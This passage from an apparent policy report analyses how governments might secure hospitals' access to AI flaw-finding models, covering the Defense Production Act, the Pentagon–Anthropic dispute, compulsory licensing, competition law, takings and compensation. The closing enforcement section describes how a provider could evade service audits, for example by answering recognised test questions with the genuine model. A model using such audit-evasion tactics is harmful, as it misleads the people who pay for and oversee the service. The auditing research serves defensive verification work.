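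A priority order for hospitals could avoid most of these disputes. The hospitals want the flaw-finding model for defence, so they could accept the developer's usual restrictions. The order would still fail if the developer kept the model to itself, because the developer could say it did not supply the service to anyone.

The government can also use the Act to collect information. In 2023, President Biden issued an order, since rescinded, that used Title VII to make developers report on their training and on tests of their models' weaknesses. A president could use the same power to collect incident records. However, the Act restricts publishing information that a company asks the government to keep confidential, so a pool might receive very little of it.

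### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over usage restrictions. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the account Anthropic gave in a court petition. The department began using the company's Claude models in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and six months later insisted that it be allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use within 180 days.

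On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until that Friday to accept. Grantham-Philips reports in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that Anthropic faced losing its contract if it refused. Officials also threatened to declare it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act.

Hegseth never issued an order under the Act, so it is unknown exactly what one would have required. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth would most likely demand Claude without the contractual restrictions. He considered the law on this contested, though the Act's broad wording on allocation arguably favoured the government. Refusing an order is a crime, so if Anthropic had received one, it would probably have complied under protest and gone straight to court.

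Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped that threat and chosen a supply chain designation and a government-wide ban instead. The designation removed Anthropic's products from defence work, the opposite of what a supply order would have done. The department issued it in early March under two statutes meant to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries. According to Quartz, the department had never before designated an American company.

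Hegseth also claimed that defence contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. The law firm Willkie concluded in *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that this claim went beyond the statute, which covers only products and services bound for the Pentagon.

Critics also attacked the government's reasoning. Some senators called its position "incoherent", according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). The think tank R Street argues in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* that Anthropic could not be both indispensable to national defence and a threat to it. The two claims are compatible, since a government may need a product and distrust its supplier, but banning a product makes little sense if the military cannot do without it.

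In August, a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would build restrictions into Claude and block authorised military work. Anthropic argues that this reading would allow a law about hostile foreigners to be applied to every government contractor.

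On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Neither case tests whether the Defense Production Act can force a developer to drop its restrictions.

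The best reason to use priority orders early is that hospitals need to find flaws before an attack. Baker also points out that a government with this power can often get what it wants through consultation alone.

But threats like Hegseth's may make developers less willing to work with the government. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies what the government was willing to do to change their products. A developer might avoid government contracts or keep a new capability secret, since officials are unlikely to order a service they don't know exists. A priority order at the normal price and on the developer's own terms should do much less damage, especially if Congress limits such orders to declared emergencies. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes a trend of presidents of both parties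 using the Act as a general tool of economic intervention, and developers might reasonably worry about that trend if there is no limit.

### Getting supply to hospitals abroad

An emergency order normally serves the country that issues it. In April 2020, the US government asked the American company 3M to stop exporting respirators to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected, and the two sides agreed that the company would keep exporting and import more masks from its Chinese factory. In a cyber emergency, a similar request could cut off foreign hospitals from models they were already paying to use.

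The Defense Production Act could also help them, because its definition of national defence includes critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. Commerce Department rules let foreign governments and international organisations request priority support on this basis. The US government could buy hosted access through a priority order and give it to an international pool. The contract would have to allow foreign hospitals to use the model. The government would also have to permit the export, which it refused to do for Anthropic's models in June 2026.

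In 2021, the United States agreed to buy 500 million doses of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for poorer countries and supply them through COVAX. This is a precedent for a government donating what it obtains from a company, but not for compelling the company to provide it. A treaty could make such donations more reliable if each party promised the pool a fixed share of whatever it obtained under its emergency powers. Otherwise, the pool would depend on the generosity of a government facing the same emergency.

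Companies can also cooperate voluntarily under the Act. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that in June 2026 the President used the Act to prepare voluntary agreements among arms makers to deal with shortages. Members of such an agreement get some protection from antitrust claims, which could help AI developers exchange incident records, but no developer would have to join.

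### A patent licence does not include the model

Compulsory licensing also began as a way to increase supply, but it works by allowing other firms to make the product. The main international rules are in the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property.

Under article 31, a government can let someone use a patented invention without the owner's consent if it meets certain conditions:

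- The applicant must first have tried to get a licence on reasonable commercial terms. A government can waive this in a national emergency or for public non-commercial use.
- The licence must be limited to its purpose and must not stop the owner from licensing others.
- The owner must receive adequate payment and be able to seek independent review.
- The licensee must mainly supply the domestic market.

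This last condition is a problem for countries that cannot make their own medicines, since a foreign factory with a compulsory licence could export only a minor part of its output to them. Article 31bis therefore lets a country license a factory to make medicines for export to countries without enough manufacturing capacity. The exporting country ensures that the patent owner is paid, and the importing country does not have to pay again. Countries have hardly used the system. In the best-known case, the Canadian company Apotex sent HIV medicine to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009. Article 31bis covers only pharmaceutical products, so it would not help a foreign hospital obtain an AI model.

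A more basic reason a licence would not help is that it would not give a rival the model itself. Suppose a developer has patented a method that makes its flaw-finding model search code faster. A compulsory licence would let a rival use the method without the developer's permission, but the rival would not receive the weights, the training data or the engineers' knowledge of what had failed. The patent has to explain the invention but does not normally include a trained model, so the rival would still have to train its own.

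In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, so other companies could copy its vaccine without a compulsory licence. But Moderna did not teach them how to make it. The South African company Afrigen did not announce its own version until early 2022, and then only in laboratory quantities. Training an AI model, like making a vaccine, depends on knowledge that companies do not publish.

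A licence could still help a pool that had a good open model but needed a patented technique to run it. It might also help with chips, although TRIPS restricts compulsory licences for semiconductor technology to public non-commercial use and to remedying anti-competitive behaviour.

### The EU's crisis licence leaves out know-how

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025) created a crisis licence that the European Commission can grant once for the whole EU, instead of relying on separate national licences. The regulation entered into force on 19 January 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Access to inventions in EU emergencies* (2026).

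The Commission can grant a compulsory licence for a patent only after the EU has declared a crisis under one of the laws the regulation lists. The licence must be a last resort, and the patent owner must have had a chance to comment. The Commission sets the payment, taking into account the economic value of the use and any public money that helped develop the invention. The licence ends when the crisis ends.

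The licence's scope is too narrow for an AI pool. It covers patents and similar rights but does not change the rules on copyright and trade secrets. Products made under it must stay in the EU, apart from medicines licensed under a separate export system. According to the Council's statement on the provisional deal, published by Press Club Brussels, the regulation also excludes chips, gas and defence products. A cyberattack on hospitals could justify a licence only if it fell under one of the listed crisis laws, and it might not fit because those laws were written mainly for health emergencies and disruption to the EU's internal market.

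The regulation does not oblige a patent owner to disclose trade secrets, and its preamble says that nothing in the regulation should be read as requiring disclosure of know-how. However, article 13 forbids the owner to undermine the licensing process, and ECTA (2025) asks whether a licensee could use this to obtain know-how it needed. Given the preamble, it probably could not, though article 13 might still apply to active obstruction, such as giving the Commission misleading information. Even then, the Commission could not use the regulation's fines against the owner, because they apply only to licensees.

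Licensing early would give other manufacturers time to learn, which Afrigen's experience suggests they need. But it might also lead inventors to rely more on secrecy. A patent gives an inventor temporary control in return for publishing the invention, and inventors have less reason to accept that bargain if a government may license the invention to competitors. AI developers already keep their weights secret, so threatening to license their patents would add little to a pool and might lead them to publish less than they do now.

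### Refusal to supply, from Bronner to Android Auto

Competition law can require a company to supply the service itself, even outside an emergency. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. Most companies can choose their customers, so courts have been careful about treating a refusal to supply as abuse.

In the leading case, *Bronner*, an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted a larger rival to deliver its paper through the only nationwide home-delivery network. In 1998, the EU's Court of Justice held that the rival would have to do so only if the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher, had no objective justification, and concerned a service that was indispensable. The service was not indispensable, because the publisher could use the post, shops and kiosks. It was not enough to show that the paper was too small to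 afford its own network.

The Court relaxed this test for some digital platforms in February 2025. The energy company Enel wanted its JuicePass app, which helps drivers find and book charging points, to work with Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, citing security and the resources needed to develop a new template (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, *The Essential Facility Doctrine and Google Android Auto Case C-233/23*, 2025). The Italian competition authority fined Google's parent company €102 million and ordered it to make Android Auto work with such apps (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

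Google argued that JuicePass did not need Android Auto because more drivers were using the app even without it, according to Van Bael & Bellis (2025). The Court held that this did not settle the case. If a dominant company has developed a platform for others to use, refusing access can be abusive even when access would only make the other company's product more attractive. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) linked the stricter *Bronner* test to the owner's property rights, freedom of contract and incentive to invest. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains that these concerns are weaker when the owner has already opened the platform to others.

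Google could still refuse if access was technically impossible or would compromise the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise, it had to develop the template within a reasonable time and could charge an appropriate price.

Lawyers disagree about how widely the judgment applies. *Landmark Judgment in Refusal to Deal Doctrine* argues against extending it beyond digital platforms and notes that it is unclear how to tell whether a company built a platform for others. Tech Policy Press' *Interoperability in the EU* reports that, before the judgment, the Court's adviser contrasted Android Auto with Microsoft's operating system, which was not mainly meant to be freely available to other developers.

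US law is narrower. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a telephone company's alleged discrimination against rivals that needed its network did not breach antitrust law. The Court warned that forced sharing could reduce the incentive to invest and would make judges set prices and terms, which they are poorly suited to do.

The Court did not rule out liability in cases like *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a dominant ski company ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival and refused to sell the rival lift tickets even at full price. That refusal suggested the company was sacrificing profit to harm its rival. In *Trinko*, the Court placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability.

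### A security firm that cannot get the model

Suppose a security firm checks hospitals' software for flaws. A developer has a restricted model that can find such flaws, and it refuses to let the firm use the model while selling a similar service to the same hospitals.

| Test | What the firm would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| *Bronner* | The model has no substitute, and the refusal would probably eliminate competition from the firm | The firm loses while it can use a comparable model |
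| *Android Auto* | The developer built the platform for outside companies, and the refusal harms competition | The firm has a reasonable case if the developer already admits its competitors |
| *Trinko* | Usually, the developer ended a profitable relationship to harm a rival | The firm loses if it was never a customer |

The firm would first have to prove that the developer was dominant. That would have been difficult in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both offered advanced cyber models to vetted users. If every developer refused, the firm might have no suitable model and still be unable to show that any one developer was dominant.

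The firm's claim is stronger because the developer has its own security service and so competes with the firm. A hospital network that wanted the model only for its own defence would have a much weaker case, because it does not compete with the developer. The firm might therefore get access when the hospitals could not, though the hospitals could hire it.

Security is a better reason for refusing access to a flaw-finding model than for excluding a charging app. The developer could argue that a careless firm might let attackers use the model. But the Court's exception in *Android Auto* concerned the security of the platform, and the danger here is mainly to other people's systems. A court would probably take that danger seriously too, but it should ask why the developer gave similar firms access and whether closer monitoring would be enough. An export ban would be a simpler defence, since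 competition law is unlikely to punish a company for obeying its home government.

Even a successful case might come too late. Enel first asked Google for access in 2018, more than six years before the Court's judgment. Authorities can act faster through interim measures. In December 2025, while still investigating Meta, the Italian authority ordered the company to suspend WhatsApp terms that could exclude rival AI chatbots.

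An early order could keep security firms in business before they lose their customers and staff, since a final ruling cannot easily revive a firm that has closed. But it could also discourage developers from opening their models to outside firms. Under *Android Auto*, a dominant developer that admits some outside firms may find it harder to refuse the next one, while *Bronner* still protects a developer that keeps its model for internal use. Authorities could reduce this risk by letting developers run small trials with selected defenders before treating a model as an open platform.

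## Property rights, trade secrets and compensation

If a government ordered a developer to share its models or data with a public pool, the developer would probably argue that the government was taking its property. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. If the developer won, the pool could therefore usually still go ahead, but taxpayers would bear the cost instead of the developer.

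### The raisin reserve

The closest American precedent for a set-aside is a dispute over raisins regulated under a 1937 farm-price law. A government committee made up largely of people in the raisin business could require growers to hand over part of their crop free of charge. It demanded 47 per cent in 2002–03 and 30 per cent in 2003–04. The committee could sell these raisins to exporters or foreign governments, or donate them. Growers were entitled to any money left after export subsidies and expenses, but in one of those years there was none.

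Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew raisins and also packed them for other growers, refused to set any aside for the government's reserve. According to FindLaw's copy of the judgment, they turned away the government's trucks. The government fined them about $480,000, the value of the missing raisins, and just over $200,000 for disobeying. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the reserve was a taking.

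The Hornes accepted that the government could have limited their sales, which might have cost them just as much. But growers would still have owned the raisins they couldn't sell, whereas the committee owned the raisins in the reserve. When a government restricts how people use their property, American courts normally decide whether it owes compensation by weighing the economic effect, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the character of the restriction. But if the government takes the property itself, it has to pay, even for a small part. On this reasoning, a 2 per cent reserve would be a taking just as the 47 per cent reserve was, though the government would owe less.

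The government also argued that growers had a choice, since they could sell their grapes for wine or plant something else. The Court replied that selling raisins is an ordinary use of property, not a special benefit that the government can offer in return for half the crop. Otherwise, a city could let landlords rent out their buildings only if they gave it some of the flats to use as offices.

The Court distinguished a 1929 case in which Maryland required oyster packers to hand over 10 per cent of their shells, because the oysters had originally belonged to the state. A government that supplied a developer with public health records or computing time might use the same argument to ask for a share of the result.

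The Court measured compensation by the raisins' market value and refused to deduct the programme's general benefits, such as stronger demand for raisins. Congress therefore probably could not count a safer internet as payment for a developer's tokens.

### Pesticide data and the price of a licence

A company can more easily lose the exclusive use of information, as the pesticide maker Monsanto found in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit safety tests. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data. Federal law let the agency use those data when assessing a rival's product and also publish much of the safety information. Monsanto argued that both practices took its property.

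The Court agreed that a trade secret, information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, can be property if its owner takes care to protect it. But the outcome depended on what the law had led Monsanto to expect when it submitted the data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No taking |
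| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A guarantee that the agency would not publish trade secrets or use them for a rival | A taking, if Monsanto did not receive adequate payment |
| After 30 September 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new ingredients; rivals then had to offer payment until the fifteenth year; the agency could publish most safety data | No taking |

For the data from 1972 to 1978, Monsanto had a claim only if it had marked them as trade secrets when it submitted them.

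A rival that wanted to rely on the data first had to offer to pay. If the companies could not agree on a price, either could start binding arbitration, and courts could review the award only for fraud or misrepresentation. An owner that refused to take part lost its right to payment. The dispute could not delay the rival's registration. The Court did not rule on the arbitration system in 1984 because no one had yet used it on Monsanto's data. In 1985, it rejected the objection that only a court could set the price.

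Monsanto complained that the scheme mainly helped its competitors. The Court held that the scheme could still serve a public use, since Congress had a legitimate interest in sparing companies from repeating expensive research. A pool for American hospitals would easily meet the public-use requirement. If the pool also served foreign hospitals, Congress could argue that flaws found abroad are often in software Americans also use.

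Under the statute's stricter rule for foreign companies, the agency could not give the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide makers unless the owner consented. AI developers would probably want a similar rule against foreign rivals, and an international pool could adopt one without excluding foreign hospitals.

In *Horne*, the Supreme Court explained that Monsanto had received a licence to sell dangerous chemicals in return for its data, whereas raisins are "a healthy snack". An AI model that can break into computers is arguably closer to the pesticides in Monsanto's case. That comparison supports a government demand for safety tests or incident records, because the pesticide statute also required information about hazards. It gives much less support to a demand for a free share of capacity, since the statute never required Monsanto to give away any pesticide.

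### When outsiders can demand access

A company may also have a claim when the law makes it admit people to its property. California required farms to let union organisers in for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), six Supreme Court justices held that this was a taking, and that the limits on the visits' time and purpose affected only how much compensation was due. The three dissenters thought California had only regulated the farms' right to exclude people, and feared that the majority's approach would make many ordinary regulations impractical.

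The majority answered that safety inspections could continue. A government can require access as a condition of a permit if the access relates to the risks of the permitted activity and is roughly proportionate to them. The Court gave inspections of pesticides, medicines and nuclear material as examples. It also distinguished an earlier case about a shopping centre with 25,000 visitors a day, because a business open to the public has less power to choose whom it admits.

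### Four designs for an AI pool

*Reserved capacity.* *Horne* is a strong precedent against a law that makes a developer reserve a fixed share of its output for a pool without payment. Echeverria and Blumm, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, point out that the case raises questions about many kinds of personal property, including patents. But no court appears to have applied it to computing time, and a developer keeps its chips after the pool has used them. A government could therefore argue that it was only regulating a service. In 1987, the Supreme Court let regulators cap the rent that power companies charged cable companies already using their poles. A cap on what existing hospital customers pay would thus be legally safer than an order to serve hospitals that the developer has turned away.

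Congress could avoid much of this dispute by taxing developers and using the money to buy tokens. The tax might cost a developer as much as a free set-aside would, but ordinary taxes are not takings. The tax should apply generally, because a charge for permission to sell a model might face the same test as a payment for a land-use permit. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that a government demanding such a payment must show that it relates to the project's effects. The requirement that satellite companies reserve channels for education is a weaker precedent for AI because those companies use public airwaves, much as the packers used Maryland's oysters.

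*Hosted access for evaluators.* If the United States required a licence to release a model, testing the model for dangerous abilities would fit the inspection exception in *Cedar Point* well. It currently requires no such licence, so a developer could rely on the case's main holding about compelled access. But that case concerned people who physically entered a farm, and it is untested whether the same rule covers an evaluator who sends requests to a server. The inspection exception would not cover hospitals that wanted to use the model to search their own software, because they would not be inspecting the model.

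A developer would have its strongest claim against a requirement to transfer model weights. Unlike the Hornes, it would keep a copy of what it handed over, but much of the weights' value comes from competitors not having them. AI companies depend heavily on trade-secret law because other intellectual property protection is fairly thin, according to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. Even the pesticide statute generally protected manufacturing processes from publication, and weights resemble those more than safety tests. Advance notice might not defeat the claim, because the government would be demanding the product itself.

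Compensation could also be very large. A developer that sells only hosted access has no market price for a copy of its model, and would probably value a copy by the sales it expected to lose. A closed pool would owe less than one that published the weights. For example, a licensed host that served only hospitals would do much less damage to the developer's business than a public download. In *Monsanto*, Justice O'Connor distinguished between publishing a secret and using it inside an agency, since a company that accepts internal use has not necessarily accepted publication.

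*Monsanto* strongly supports a duty to report AI incidents, provided the law takes effect before the incidents happen. Much of what makes a report useful, such as which permissions an agent had and how staff stopped it, may not be a trade secret. The government should be more careful about publishing technical details. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, ruling that it took the tobacco companies' trade secrets. A pool that published only findings would mostly avoid this problem.

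### xAI's challenge to California

A current lawsuit over California's AB 2013 tests some of these arguments on AI. The law requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block it on 29 December 2025. Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act* explains the company's argument that revealing the amount and types of data it uses would destroy its power to keep that information from others. The law is modest, but Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the suit worth following because of the constitutional arguments it previews.

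In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. The judge did not need to decide whether datasets can be trade secrets.

According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), xAI's takings claim was unlikely to succeed as written because the company had described its secrets only in general terms. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder for xAI to explain why it cannot do the same.

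The law also covers systems that developers released before California enacted it, when they had no notice of the duty. This gives xAI a better argument, but *Monsanto* supports it only partly. Monsanto had a claim where the government had expressly promised secrecy, and California never made xAI such a promise. However, Monsanto had chosen to submit its data to a regulator in return for a licence, while xAI had kept its information to itself. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November.

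### The free-speech objection

xAI also argues that California is forcing it to speak. The First Amendment protects companies from some compelled speech as well as from censorship, but courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to state plain facts about its products. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision about advertising, the government can generally require factual, uncontroversial information if the duty is reasonably related to its aim and not too burdensome.

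Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the California law to an ingredient label and say that courts have consistently rejected similar objections. The comparison is good, but courts have not always rejected such objections. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of another California law, which made social networks report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this required companies to express views on controversial subjects.

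A duty to report an incident's time, the systems affected and the agent's actions should therefore be fairly safe from this objection. A duty to publish the company's opinion on whether its model threatens humanity would be more vulnerable to it. Confidential reports to a pool's manager might also burden speech less than public statements, though a court could still ask why the manager needed them.

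Reserving capacity for hospitals should cause fewer problems. In 1996, a federal appeals court rejected a free-speech challenge to the rule that satellite television companies reserve capacity for educational programmes. A developer expresses even less through a hospital's search for flaws in its own software than a satellite company does through a programme it carries.

### Property and business freedom in the EU

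Companies can make similar arguments under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business. Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property, and allows the authorities to take it only in the public interest, under the law and for fair compensation paid in good time. It also allows the law to regulate the use of property where the general interest requires it. Under article 52, any limit on these rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

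The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to compulsory sharing in *Sky Österreich* (2013). Sky had bought exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria. An EU directive let other broadcasters use short extracts in news programmes, and Sky could charge only the extra cost of giving them access to its signal, which was zero. The Court upheld the rule. Sky could not rely on its property rights, because the directive was already in force when it bought them. The limit on its business freedom was proportionate, because the extracts were short and a higher price might have kept some broadcasters from informing the public.

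This judgment is the best European precedent for a pool that pays only the cost of supply, and it also supports the cost-based fees of the European Health Data Space. However, it concerned 90-second extracts, which do not replace a football match, whereas a hospital with free access to a model may stop paying for it. A company that spent heavily on a dataset before the EU adopted the Health Data Space law would have a better claim to higher compensation, since it did not know of the duty when it invested.

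The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 would not block a pool. It protects companies against people who unlawfully obtain, use or disclose their secrets, but it gives companies no exclusive right to the information. It also allows laws that require companies to disclose secrets in the public interest. A pool statute would still have to comply with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and confidentiality duties like those in the AI Act would help it do so.

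European courts also expect a company to explain concretely how disclosure would harm it. In 2020, the Court of Justice let the EU's medicines regulator release a clinical study report over the objections of the drug company PTC Therapeutics, because the company had not done so. An AI developer that marked an entire incident log as secret would probably also have difficulty justifying the claim.

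Nobody has tested these rules on a compulsory transfer of weights. A developer would call it a deprivation of property that requires fair compensation. The government could answer that the developer keeps its own copy and that the law only regulates its use. This answer would be much more convincing if a secure host held the second copy and served only approved hospitals.

### Sharing the cost of chemical tests

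The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, has a working method for pricing compulsory data sharing. Companies must register chemicals they make or import in quantities of at least a tonne a year. Before testing a chemical on vertebrates, a company must find out whether someone has already done the test and, if so, ask the owner to share the results.

The companies must make every effort to divide the cost in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. If they fail, the newcomer can go to the European Chemicals Agency, which can let the newcomer rely on the results once it has paid a share of the cost. The owner of the results can sue in a national court if it thinks the share was too small. After 12 years, other companies can use the study summaries for their own registrations without paying.

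If a test cost €600,000, the first newcomer pays the owner €300,000. When a third company joins, it pays €200,000, which the first two split equally, so each company's share is now €200,000. Under rules from 2016, companies must itemise their costs and plan for such refunds.

AI developers could share the cost of safety tests in the same way. If several of them had to measure whether their models could help someone build a weapon, they could split the cost of designing the test, though each would still have to run it on its own model. The method does not suit incident records, because the cost of an incident to the developer has little to do with the record's value to others. Hosted access is also different, since every additional user takes up capacity.

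### Claims under investment treaties

A foreign developer might also bring a claim under an investment treaty. In these treaties, states promise to compensate each other's investors for expropriation and to treat them fairly. Many let the investor take the state directly to arbitration. A developer normally cannot use such a treaty against its home state, so an American developer would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment against a US requirement.

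To bring a treaty claim abroad, the developer would first need a qualifying investment in the host country, such as a data centre or subsidiary. Selling hosted access from California might not be enough. The developer would also need an applicable investment treaty. The United States has none with the EU as a whole, although it has treaties with some eastern member states, including Poland.

Governments have won arbitration cases about public health. The tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets, which required large health warnings and limited each brand to one version. In 2016, the arbitrators rejected the claim and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. They held that a trademark does not entitle its owner to use it free of regulation. But arbitrators might find it closer to expropriation if a pool required developers to supply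 model weights for free, because Uruguay only restricted what Philip Morris could sell.

Some treaties also forbid governments from forcing investors to transfer technology. The United States' 2012 model treaty bans requirements to transfer technology or other proprietary knowledge to a person in the host country, with exceptions for some compulsory licences, among others. Requiring a company to hand over model weights could breach such a clause, though requiring it to provide hosted access is less likely to.

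Arbitrators usually award money and cannot repeal a law. But defending a claim can cost millions of dollars, and the threat of one might discourage a small country from requiring developers to contribute to a pool. Paying developers for their contributions would reduce the risk considerably.

### How much should the pool pay?

The price affects how much the pool can afford and whether developers want to supply it. The table uses the earlier example of setting aside 200 billion tokens a day, with a list price of $5 per million tokens and a running cost of $0.50 per million. It assumes that the model cost $2 billion to train and stays useful for one year.

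| What the pool pays | Pool's annual bill | Developer's result if customers wanted the tokens | Developer's result if the chips would have been idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | Loses $365 million | Loses $36.5 million |
| Running cost | $36.5 million | Loses $328.5 million | Breaks even |
| Running cost plus 2 per cent of the training cost | $76.5 million | Loses $288.5 million | Gains $40 million |
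| List price | $365 million | Breaks even | Gains $328.5 million |

If the pool pays nothing, it can spend its budget on vetting users and helping hospitals repair the flaws they find. The developer loses at most 2 per cent of its revenue in this example, which probably would not stop it from building models. The duty would weaken incentives more if it covered only flaw-finding models, because a developer could avoid it by building something else.

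If the pool pays only a model's running cost, it contributes nothing to the cost of training, and the developer has a reason to serve customers who pay more first when capacity is short. Adding a share of the training cost, as REACH does with the cost of tests, is fairer to the developer. The pool would then need auditors, since a developer could count other research as part of the model's cost.

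Paying list price preserves developers' incentive to build, but at that price a pool with $50 million a year could buy only about a seventh of the set-aside. If an American court ruled the set-aside a taking, the pool would owe market value, which may be less than list price. Developers already sell delayed processing at about half price, so a pool that accepted overnight service could argue for a similar discount.

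Arbitration is most useful when no market price exists, as with a restricted model that the developer does not sell. The arbitrator needs to be told what to measure. In an early pesticide case, the arbitrators awarded the data's owner a royalty on its rival's sales as well as a share of the testing costs. A pool that expected to pay only costs could not afford many such awards. The statute could instead limit the arbitrator to costs and a reasonable return, although an American developer could still sue for the difference if the award fell below market value. The statute should also give the hospitals access at a provisional price until the arbitrator decides, as the pesticide statute let rivals register their products before the arbitrators had decided what they owed.

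## Enforcement when the producer is a private company

Even if a developer has a valid duty to provide a pool with 2 per cent of its tokens at an agreed price, the pool's manager still has to measure what the developer owes, check what arrives, prove any shortfall and get a remedy before the model is obsolete. A reluctant developer can fall short in many ways that look like ordinary technical problems.

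### Measuring the share

The manager needs a reliable total to calculate 2 per cent, and only the developer knows it. The developer in the earlier example serves 10 trillion tokens a day. If it reports 8 trillion, perhaps by leaving out what it serves through a cloud partner, the pool loses 40 billion tokens a day, enough to search 20 hospital networks. An auditor can compare the report with figures that are harder to falsify, such as revenue, cloud partners' invoices, the number of chips and the electricity they use. These should expose a large understatement, though they don't give an exact count.

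The developer can also overstate what it delivers. Some developers charge for the reasoning a model writes before it answers but keep that reasoning hidden. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IMMACULATE* that an inflated count of hidden tokens leaves no trace in the answer. A developer could use up a hospital's quota by charging for tokens the model never produced. Comparing the tokens charged to hospitals and to paying customers for similar searches would catch a developer that inflated only the pool's count.

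Delay and throttling are easier to detect. A monitoring program in a few hospitals' accounts can record when access opened, how long requests take and how many fail. The manager can compare these records with those from a paying customer's account.

### Checking which model answers

A developer could deliver the full quota and still cheat by answering with a smaller, cheaper model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced an early statistical check for this. An auditor sends the same prompts repeatedly to the service and to a reference copy known to be genuine. Because a model seldom gives the same answer twice, the test compares pairs of answers position by position and counts the matches instead of looking for identical text. If answers from the service match the reference answers less often than answers from the same source match one another, the service is probably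 running something different.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and some differed more than an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test does not show why a service differs. The company may have compressed the weights to save money, added a hidden watermark to the text or set the model up wrongly.

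A determined company can evade such checks. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish original models from compressed versions, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking the models to identify themselves did not help either. They usually named their model family correctly but gave reliable details, such as their size, less than 5 per cent of the time. A company can also send only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the real one.

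Auditing is harder because honest companies run the same model with different settings, such as how randomly it chooses words. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adapted Gao and colleagues' test and a later one, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), to tolerate such differences. Neither adapted test could detect a service that answered 10 per cent of 200 requests with another model.

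Mei and colleagues' method calculates how improbable each answer would be if the genuine model had written it, adjusts for the service's overall randomness, and counts the answers that are still improbable. With 200 requests, it detected 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged ordinary honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time.

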